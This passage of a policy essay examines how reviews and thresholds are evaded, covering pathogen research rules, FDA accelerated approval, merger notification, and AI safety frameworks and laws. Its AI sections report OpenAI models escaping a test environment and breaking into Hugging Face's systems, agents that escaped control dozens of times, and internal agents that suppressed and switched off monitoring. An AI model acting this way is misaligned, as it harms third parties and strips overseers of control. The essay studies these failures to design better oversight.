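Another kind of missing case may be harmless. When the NIH institute told researchers that their work needed departmental review, it let them go through the review, change or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. A researcher who drops a dangerous experiment to avoid the review has made the project safer, and the review deserves some credit for that. But a researcher who keeps the experiment and rewords its aims has avoided the review without making the project any safer. Neither case appears in a count of referrals, so the count can't be used to distinguish them.

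GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the total number of higher-risk projects it supports. The agencies already collected much of this information and sent it to other parts of the government. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, but promised transparency once a new policy was in place.

### The policy of July 2026

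The new policy is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It replaces the P3CO guidance and a 2024 policy that was meant to supersede that guidance. It is due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain outcomes, such as easier transmission, and that could seriously harm society. Work that could produce such an outcome may be funded only if an independent body confirms that it is not in the prohibited class. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a law firm's summary, the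 lead researcher must decide whether a project belongs in either class and attest to the answer in writing before applying for money. Institutions must assess all their life sciences research, including projects that nobody suspects of being dangerous. A false statement can lead to the loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility and possible liability for defrauding the government.

This fixes much of the problem. Each proposal will have a signed statement, so auditors will at least know whom to ask about an exclusion. The penalties are also useful because they apply to failing to declare a risk.

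But the decision now starts even closer to the project, with the scientist whose grant depends on it, and the independent body sees only what researchers, institutions and agencies pass on. The worst classification also leads to a ban rather than a review, which gives researchers a stronger motive to avoid it. The boundaries depend on judgements of likelihood, since a project is prohibited if the risk is "substantial" and sent to review if it is "non-trivial". *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

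### Classification disputes in AI

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get one. OpenAI later added that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3, which the company had already assessed. That is a sensible reason for a lighter review, but the scope of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also depends on the word "frontier", so the label used to justify omitting GPT-4.1's report helps determine which models the company must test. Labeling a model "experimental" can have a similar effect.

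The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026, had higher stakes because SB 53 by then required OpenAI to follow its own framework. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against such a model acting on its own goals, and that OpenAI broke the law by releasing it without them.

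OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. The Midas Project disputed OpenAI's reading of the framework. It also disputed the evidence about autonomy, because OpenAI had relied on indirect tests.

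OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it treated the model as High. It was much less cautious about long-range autonomy, where it also lacked a definitive test but accepted indirect evidence that the model did not have the ability. Each choice may be defensible, but together they left the model classified as High without one of the safeguards that, on the watchdog's reading, this classification required.

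The ambiguity also favoured OpenAI, which had written the framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, and there is a good case for reading safety frameworks the same way, because a company could then gain nothing from loose wording. OpenAI may still have intended its reading all along. The watchdog's complaint alone does not establish a violation, and any action is up to California's Attorney General.

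Loose wording is common in these documents. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve substantially without new ideas. Most did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

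METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development sounds more favourable, but a condition can be too vague to count as a specified threshold. The scores reflect the graders' judgement of documents rather than of companies' conduct. A company could apply a vague framework strictly, but if it didn't, outsiders would find that difficult to show.

The European Union's AI Act lets companies classify their own AI systems. It lists certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, as high-risk and imposes duties on the companies that provide systems for them. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task, preparatory work or improving what a person has already done, so software that converts job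 applications to a standard format could qualify. A listed system that profiles people, such as software that builds profiles of applicants to rank them, is always high-risk.

The provider makes this assessment itself. It must write the assessment down before selling the system and show it to the authorities if they ask. The authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that mislabelled it to escape the rules. The text adopted in 2024 also required providers to register exempted systems in an EU database, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty. According to The National Law Review, amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. There is therefore little experience yet of how providers will use the exemption.

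### Drafting rules that are harder to escape

Rule-makers can replace some labels with observable facts. The War Powers Resolution could start its time limit when American forces have fired on people, or come under fire, on more than a set number of days. The Libyan campaign would have met that test whatever anyone called it. An AI framework could cover every model above a stated amount of training computation, as SB 53 does, and every model that a company sells to the public.

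Lists of facts also have gaps. In November 2021 the American government extended its controls on dangerous pathogens to certain hybrids of the original SARS virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. In October 2022 Boston University researchers reported a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains. GAO noted that the new entry did not cover it because it contained no material from the original SARS virus. A broader phrase might have covered it. The sensible design is to send a case to review if it meets the listed facts or if anyone responsible judges it dangerous, so that judgement can add cases to the review but never remove them.

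Where a rule allows exclusions, the decider should have to give written reasons for each one before acting. Outsiders were able to contest OpenAI's decision to leave out the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex because the company had publicly explained it. Written reasons can turn into boilerplate, but an auditor can still use boilerplate to find the cases to examine, and dating the reasons makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

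Organisations should also publish how many cases they considered, how many they excluded and on what grounds. A single year's total is little evidence of a problem, since 95 exclusions out of 100 may all be correct. A rise from 60 to 95 while the work stays much the same would be a reason to look closer. These counts contain little confidential information, and officials at two of the HHS agencies told GAO they supported releasing such aggregate figures.

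The War Powers record suggests that publication alone is not enough. Presidents' reports were open enough for Bridgeman to count 38 that described actual or imminent hostilities, and the missing citations were never secret, yet for decades almost nobody with the power to object did so. Some body other than the decider therefore needs the authority to overturn a classification and a practical way to use it. European regulators will have that authority over exempted AI systems. Congress formally has it but may need a two-thirds majority to use it.

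## Reviews attached to a stage that can be skipped or come too late

A review can miss the danger even when everyone classifies the case honestly, because it comes at the wrong time. Many reviews take place when a project reaches a certain stage, such as the sale of a drug or the public release of an AI model. If harm can occur before that stage, the review is too late to prevent it. The organisation may also be able to postpone the stage, and with it the review, while getting most of the benefits of reaching it. If the review is scheduled for after the stage, the organisation already has what it wanted and may be in no hurry to finish the review.

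### Drugs sold before the proof of benefit

American drug regulators have decades of experience with late reviews. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A cancer drug might qualify by shrinking tumours. The company must then normally run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug helps patients, but it may sell the drug in the meantime.

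There is a good reason to let a company sell a drug before a longer trial is finished, since some patients would die waiting. But the company earns money from the drug in the meantime, and a bad result could end those sales. Recruiting also gets harder, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might assign them to something else.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 onwards. It counted each use of a drug separately, and 46 uses had more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of these uses and did not show either for 19. The other seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

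The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, so at least nine gained it without evidence that patients lived longer or better. Many conversions relied on trials showing that the cancer took longer to progress, which may not matter to a patient who lives no longer. The later review was therefore often lenient as well as slow. But it did not erode in every respect, since the time it took to withdraw a failed use fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period studied.

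The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. By the date of approval, the agency must set conditions for the trial, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months. The Act also gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

Requiring an early start gives the company a reason to recruit patients quickly, because before approval each week's delay in starting the trial also delays sales of the drug by a week. The requirement is still discretionary, but the regulator decides whether to impose it, not the company that would bear the cost. It doesn't guarantee that a trial will finish on time, and it is too recent for a five-year follow-up like the one above.

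### Safeguards due at release

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* had the opposite problem, because it required most safeguards before release but some of the risk came earlier. Apart from security controls, only models rated Critical needed safeguards during development. There was one partial exception: a model rated High in cybersecurity needed safeguards against misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) before any large-scale use inside the company.

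The emphasis on release was reasonable when OpenAI adopted it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If a model can do little damage by itself, the main danger is that a malicious outsider will use it, and outsiders can't normally do so until it is released. But a model that can break into computers without help is dangerous before release.

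In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July.

A release review could not have prevented this, because the harm occurred during testing. A separate measurement question is whether either model had reached Critical and so should already have had the fuller safeguards. The framework's timing was only part of the problem. OpenAI was also supposed to have security controls during development, and the isolated environment it had in place failed.

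The record on monitoring is better evidence of a gap between stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the breach, explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns by trial and reward). It had not monitored every other training run or test in which a model could use tools. Better coverage might not have stopped the breach, but OpenAI had been wrong to think it could safely monitor those other runs and tests less.

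The framework's protection could shrink without anyone weakening it. A company could review every release as thoroughly in 2026 as in 2025 and still cover less of the total risk, because more of it now arose before release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the wider trend as risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

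### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the breach. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

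California alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) enter other organisations' systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

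OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. These are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. Some allegations concern internal deployment. OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

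Bonta wants court orders changing how OpenAI operates, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties may matter least, since they would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The court might count differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a violation, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

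OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its continuing contact with the Attorney General. But Bonta's office complains that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on them.

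A suit of this kind can make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, which should make it more willing to review its own testing. The suit also doesn't require the company to have declared that a threshold was crossed. But it comes after the harm, and if the company loses because of incidents it reported itself, other companies may decide to count fewer incidents.

### What SB 53 requires before release

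The state brings neither of its two claims under SB 53. One possible reason is that the statute requires little of developers before they use a model internally. A developer must describe how it manages the risk from internal use and send the state periodic summaries, but neither duty requires it to wait for approval. The alleged attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a similar incident could begin and end long before the next summary was due.

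The law's main public report comes at a later stage. A large developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The report covers the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results. A company that keeps a model for its own use doesn't have to publish this report.

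Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But according to the same summary, a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and nobody appears to have been hurt in July. The breach might qualify under another heading, for a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls, but a developer could argue that escaping from a test environment is not deception.

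SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so a strict framework could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it designated under the law, covers external deployment but internal use only in some cases. The *Preparedness Framework* goes further in places, and OpenAI says it will use that document for practices that exceed current legal requirements. The company's promises about earlier stages may therefore be the hardest to enforce.

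### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

Two days after the suit, OpenAI described a broader system in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The system divides a model's life into three stages. In research, the company trains and tests the model in isolated environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, it becomes available to other people and organisations. A model has to pass a safety review to advance to the next stage, and at each stage OpenAI assesses whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach.

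The review before internal deployment is the most important addition, because a model gains a lot of access at that point. Employees can let it use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. The research stage also needs protection, since the model is already running and nobody yet knows much about how it behaves. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

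OpenAI conducts these reviews itself. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on launches, and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. Read literally, this wording makes the advisory group's involvement optional. But under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group receives the test results of every covered model before deployment. Its role may therefore be optional mainly at the two earlier stages, where the reviews are newest and outsiders see least. OpenAI may also just have worded the sentence loosely.

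If the chief executive's power to accept remaining risk covers the new reviews as well as launches, a model could advance over the reviewers' objections without a formal waiver. A written rule could prevent this by requiring a named person to sign each exception, give reasons, and send it to the board committee before the model advances.

OpenAI was still writing some of these rules in the autumn. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used for nuclear plants. OpenAI called such cases "an aspirational north star" and was working on a framework to codify the practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make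 training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

There is some evidence that OpenAI will act on bad findings. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision was costly, but OpenAI made it at the release stage, where it already had a review. Holding a model back from the public also does not reduce the harm it could cause inside the company.

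The evidence from the earlier stages is less convincing. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reported that OpenAI paused the internal deployment of an experimental model after incidents. On 20 September, a model in training got limited access to the internet despite the new isolation, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. These pauses show that the company will stop work after something goes wrong. A review before each stage is meant to stop work before anything goes wrong, and the best evidence of success would be a record of models that failed a review before internal deployment and before causing an incident.

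Outsiders have started to examine these stages, but they don't decide whether a model may advance. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose first assessments will cover models during training and internal use. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. One of them, Transluce, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to its safety case documentation, but it can't publish its results about models that stay inside the company. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers complained the access was much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

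### "Experimental" releases

A company can also postpone the official stage while giving customers the product. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, under the label "experimental". Paying subscribers could use it immediately, and Google opened it to free users within a week. By then, Google had not yet published a model card, the document that reports a model's capabilities and safety tests.

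Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental, and that the company would publish one when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already done safety testing, including attempts by testers to make the model misbehave. If so, the experimental label delayed only publication, not the testing. But outsiders could not check the tests, and the public was already using the model.

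Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. If it had waited until general availability on 17 June, the public would have used the model for 12 weeks without one. Google chose the date of general availability, so it could have made the gap even longer.

An experimental release can be safer than releasing a model to everyone at once, because a few hundred testers may find a problem before millions of people encounter it. But if "experimental" means that access is limited, a rule can refer to that limit directly. It could require a short safety report before anyone outside the company uses a model, and a full one before the number of users passes, say, 10,000.

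SB 53 leaves some room for dispute about what counts as deployment. It defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, which seems to cover any public release, whatever the company calls it. But it exempts access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model, and a company that releases an experimental model to collect feedback might try to rely on this exemption. The argument would be weak if the company charged millions of people for the model, but stronger for a free trial with a few thousand users.

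### Which stages need a review, and what it costs

Adding reviews at earlier stages has diminishing returns, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. An undetected flaw would cause 10 units of harm to society during training and testing, 30 during internal use and 60 after release. Flaws are harder to find in an unfinished model, so a review before training finds the flaw 30% of the time, one before internal use 60% of the time and one before release 90% of the time. Finding it prevents all later harm. Without review, the expected harm is 10 units.

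| Reviews held | Expected loss averted | Gain from the added review |
|---|---|---|
| Before release only | 5.4 | |
| Before internal use and release | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Before training, internal use and release | 8.3 | 0.7 |

If each review costs 1, the review before internal use is worth having and the one before training is not. But if models become able to do more damage during testing, so that the harm is split 40, 20 and 40, the review before training adds 1.5 and becomes worth having. The right set of review stages therefore depends on where harm can occur, and a developer should reconsider it as models become more capable. The example somewhat overstates the value of the extra reviews, because it assumes that each has an independent chance of finding the flaw. In practice, reviewers who use similar tests tend to miss the same things. The example also leaves out the cost of any pause that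 follows a bad finding.

OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the computing power and delay involved. In August 2026 it estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) being monitored, though the figure varied a lot between activities. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It said the work on its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of this came from the one-off work of rebuilding systems after the breach, so a routine review should be less of a burden.

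Holding such reviews puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals don't hold them. OpenAI says its autumn pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. It has proposed common standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to pass a set capability level. These standards would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, but the proposal leaves open how to enforce them.

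The evidence from July supports reviewing models that can act on computers by themselves at three points: before any training or testing that gives them tools, before internal deployment, and before any outside access. The first review can be fairly light for most runs. It mainly has to confirm that the environment is isolated, that monitoring is on and that someone can stop the run quickly. OpenAI's controls can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. This disrupts work much less than an 11-day pause, but it helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

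Internal deployment needs a fuller review, because the model has more access and the company can keep it at that stage indefinitely. The approval should also expire after a few months or when the model gains important new tools. Otherwise the company could review a model once, for a small staff trial, and later give it access to most of the company's systems without reviewing it again.

As with drugs, some evidence will only become available after release, because large numbers of users do things that testers don't think of. A developer should therefore have the follow-up study designed, paid for and running by the day of release, with a set date on which access narrows automatically if the results haven't arrived.

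## Keeping the measurement below the line, or not measuring

A numerical trigger leaves less room for argument than a word like "hostilities", but the party it constrains can often influence the number. Without lying, a company can keep a case slightly below the threshold, divide it into several smaller ones, or avoid taking the measurement.

### Staying just under a threshold

Economists detect near misses by looking for bunching, an unusually large number of cases just below a threshold. In an invented example, factories need a stricter permit if they emit 100 tonnes or more of a pollutant a year, and a researcher counts the factories at each level of emissions.

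| Yearly emissions (tonnes) | Factories expected | Factories observed |
|---|---|---|
| 85 to 90 | 52 | 52 |
| 90 to 95 | 48 | 48 |
| 95 to 100 | 44 | 66 |
| 100 to 105 | 40 | 22 |
| 105 to 110 | 36 | 32 |
| 110 to 115 | 32 | 32 |

The researcher estimates the expected figures by drawing a smooth line through the bands further from the threshold, where factories have little reason to adjust their emissions, and extending it across the middle. There are 22 more factories than expected just below 100 tonnes and 22 fewer above it, so about 22 factories have probably moved from above the threshold to below it.

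The counts don't show which of the 66 factories moved, or how. Some may have fitted filters, which is what the rule was meant to encourage. Others may have taken their readings on a quiet day. A regulator needs separate evidence to tell these apart.

American merger law provides a real example of a review triggered by a number that the parties can influence. It protects competition rather than safety, but there are enough cases to study. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the competition authorities of a merger above a certain value and then wait, usually up to 30 days, while officials examine it. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold.

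Kepler and colleagues sorted 19,886 deals announced between 2001 and early 2020 into bands $2.5 million wide. The band just below the threshold contained 176 deals, against an expected 121, and the band just above contained 96, against an expected 141. They calculated each expected figure by averaging the two neighbouring bands. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the two distorted bands are neighbours and each was used to calculate the other's expected figure. Their figures imply that the next bands out contained about 146 and 106 deals, and a straight line between those gives an expected 133 just below the threshold. The surplus there is then about 43 deals, or a third more than expected, which is still large.

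Prices also cluster at round numbers, and the threshold was $50 million at the start of the study period. But from 2005 the threshold changed every year with national income, and the researchers found no bunching at the following year's threshold or in industries that never have to notify. When they repeated their main test at 50 made-up thresholds, only one produced a stronger result than the real threshold.

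Sellers normally want a higher price, but they cooperate in keeping it below the threshold partly because buyers can also pay them in ways that are harder to value. Earnouts, which are later payments that depend on how the business performs, appeared in 16% of deals within 10% below the threshold and 11% of deals within 10% above it. The target's chief executive had a continuing economic tie to the buyer in 80% of the deals below and 68% of those above. A threshold based on price therefore has to specify how to count every form of payment. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, describes a Federal Trade Commission inquiry that found over 1,000 unreported acquisitions by five large technology companies. Many would have been reportable if the threshold had counted items such as debt and deferred pay.

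Kepler and colleagues also found signs of harm. After mergers between direct competitors just below the threshold, industry gross margins rose by 1.1 percentage points relative to those after similar mergers just above it. Their evidence on shop prices comes from only three acquisitions, too few to support a firm conclusion.

### What happens when the line moves above a case

Manipulation near the threshold is a small part of the problem. Even the larger estimate, 55 surplus deals in 19 years, is about three a year. Most small mergers go unreviewed because they are well below it, without anyone adjusting the price.

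Congress raised the notification threshold from $15 million to $50 million in 2001, and *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses that change to study the effect of exemption itself. The paper compares newly exempt mergers with larger ones that still required notification. Within each group, it also compares mergers between competitors with other mergers, since competitors have more to fear from a review. If the review had made no difference to companies' plans, the numbers of both kinds of merger should have continued to rise and fall together.

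Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. There was no such divergence among deals that still required notification. Kepler and colleagues cite Wollmann's estimate of up to 324 additional mergers between competitors a year, about a hundred times the yearly surplus of deals just under the threshold. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that where a rule-maker sets the threshold probably matters far more than cheating near it.

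The increase also means that the old review had deterred companies from proposing some mergers. A measure of coverage can't include these, because there was no case to review. An organisation that exempts a class of activity should therefore expect that activity to grow, and the riskier kinds to grow fastest.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the threshold had changed behaviour but disputed that the change was harmful. Wollmann had counted two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, but these codes are usually much broader than the markets in which companies compete. A funeral home in Ohio would count as a competitor of one in Oregon. Wollmann also couldn't show that the extra mergers raised prices, and he acknowledged that exemptions free officials to pursue other cases. The authorities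 blocked about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 after it, out of more than 3,000, so any effect on blocked mergers would be hard to detect.

These are good reasons not to call the exemption a mistake on this evidence alone, but later studies make harm more plausible. Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025), in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, looked at exempt purchases of publicly traded companies, whose prices are difficult to manipulate, and found less research spending and weaker competition afterwards than with reported mergers. In kidney dialysis, where markets are local, Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* estimates that requiring notification of every merger from 1996 to 2017 would have brought benefits of about $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. Wollmann found no bunching in that industry, which he attributed to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding notification.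 Penalties may therefore deter companies from manipulating a number while doing nothing about cases the rule leaves out.

Companies can also keep a merger's price private. Announcing it carries some risk, because the authorities may challenge an exempt merger if they hear about it. Wollmann's later paper found that about 60% of deals had no published value, and that after 2001 such deals increased by nearly 50% relative to those with published values. Bunching studies leave these deals out, so they may miss the companies that are most careful to avoid review.

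Looking for bunching is of little use for frontier AI models, because a few dozen models tested in different ways can't produce a smooth curve. An auditor would instead have to examine how a company arrived at each score, for example whether it ran a test several times and reported the lowest result.

### Splitting a project

A developer can also keep each measurement low by dividing one project into several. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case in *Commission v Spain* (2004). European law required an environmental assessment for long-distance railway lines. Spain had not carried one out for a section of track between Las Palmas and Oropesa, on the Mediterranean coast, and argued that the section was only 13.2 kilometres long and added a track to an existing line.

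The section belonged to a 251-kilometre railway project between Valencia and Tarragona. The court held that the assessment was compulsory because, if length were judged section by section, authorities could cut any long railway into short pieces and avoid assessing either the pieces or the whole. The court did not have to find that Spain had divided the line to avoid assessment. That motive would have been hard to prove, since engineers have ordinary reasons to build railways in sections.

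The usual remedy is to add the pieces together before comparing them with the threshold. Under California's SB 53, the computing used to train an AI model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company can't stay under the threshold of 10^26 operations by training a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and later training it with another 6 × 10^25.

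### Choosing not to know

It's often easiest not to measure. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested whether people avoid information that would make a selfish choice uncomfortable. In the basic version, 19 participants each chose between getting $6 while a stranger got $1 and an equal split of $5 each. The equal split was chosen by 74% of them.

In another version, choosers still knew that one option would give them $6 and the other $5, but they didn't know what the stranger would get. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, the $6 option was better for both people. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% of the 32 didn't. In the games where the payoffs hadn't been swapped, 63% of choosers took the $6, compared with 26% in the basic version.

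Someone who cared only about money would have taken the $6 in both versions, and someone determined to be fair would have clicked. Many participants seem to have been willing to act fairly if they knew their choice hurt someone, but preferred not to find out.

The original samples were small, but the result has held up. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined studies with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about the effects of their choices. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) varied the default. When participants had to click to learn the payoffs, 45% stayed ignorant, compared with 25% when they had to click either way and 3% when they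 had to click to avoid learning. Making information the default therefore removed most of the ignorance, even though participants could still avoid the information.

The participants were individuals playing for a few dollars, whereas a company has lawyers and engineers whose job is to find problems, and it may be sued if it fails to look. But a company also has a reason to stay ignorant that the participants lacked, because knowing about a problem can create a legal duty.

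Polinsky and Shavell analysed this problem for manufacturers in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). If a company must disclose whatever it learns about a product's dangers, consumers benefit from any information it has. But the company may then test less, since it can no longer keep quiet about a bad result. Voluntary disclosure can therefore leave consumers better informed. This effect disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not it knew of the danger.

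The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose a test costs a company 1, the safeguards cost 10, and there is a 30% chance that its product needs them. If the company has to add them only when a test shows they are necessary, testing costs it 4 on average (1 + 0.3 × 10) and not testing costs it nothing. A company that ignores the possible harm to others will therefore not test, however accurate the test is.

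One solution is to require the test, as OpenAI does for models covered by its *Preparedness Framework*, but the requirement has to specify how hard the testers must try. Otherwise, a company could comply by running a short test of a model without tools, and learn very little about what the model can do with tools.

### When computing power stops tracking ability

Lawmakers can avoid this problem by basing the threshold on a number companies already produce. Training compute is a good candidate because developers plan it in advance, pay for it and can count it without running a test. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk.

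Training compute is a useful trigger for review only while it is a fair guide to what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate continued, an ability that needed 10^26 operations when a law took effect would need only about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. A fixed threshold would then miss models with the ability it was set to catch.

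Some capability gains come after the main training run. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) studied techniques such as teaching a model to use tools or giving it better scaffolding. Most improved performance on the relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. A developer can also let a model work longer on each problem, or train a small model on a large one's answers. SB 53's compute total includes fine-tuning, but its definition doesn't mention the compute a model uses when it answers.

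The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it had shifted its effort to later stages of training. By that estimate, a rule that ranked models by training compute would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, though Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

The effect on SB 53 is limited for now. A company that has trained one model above the threshold stays covered as a developer, so it must still have a framework. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each frontier model separately, and an efficiently trained successor might not count as a frontier model. Smaller developers could avoid the law entirely with models as capable as those that led the field when it passed.

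*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as an initial filter to determine which models deserve closer examination, and capability tests to decide what safeguards those models need. This makes sense because a filter can be crude if it is set low enough, but a good deal then depends on the tests.

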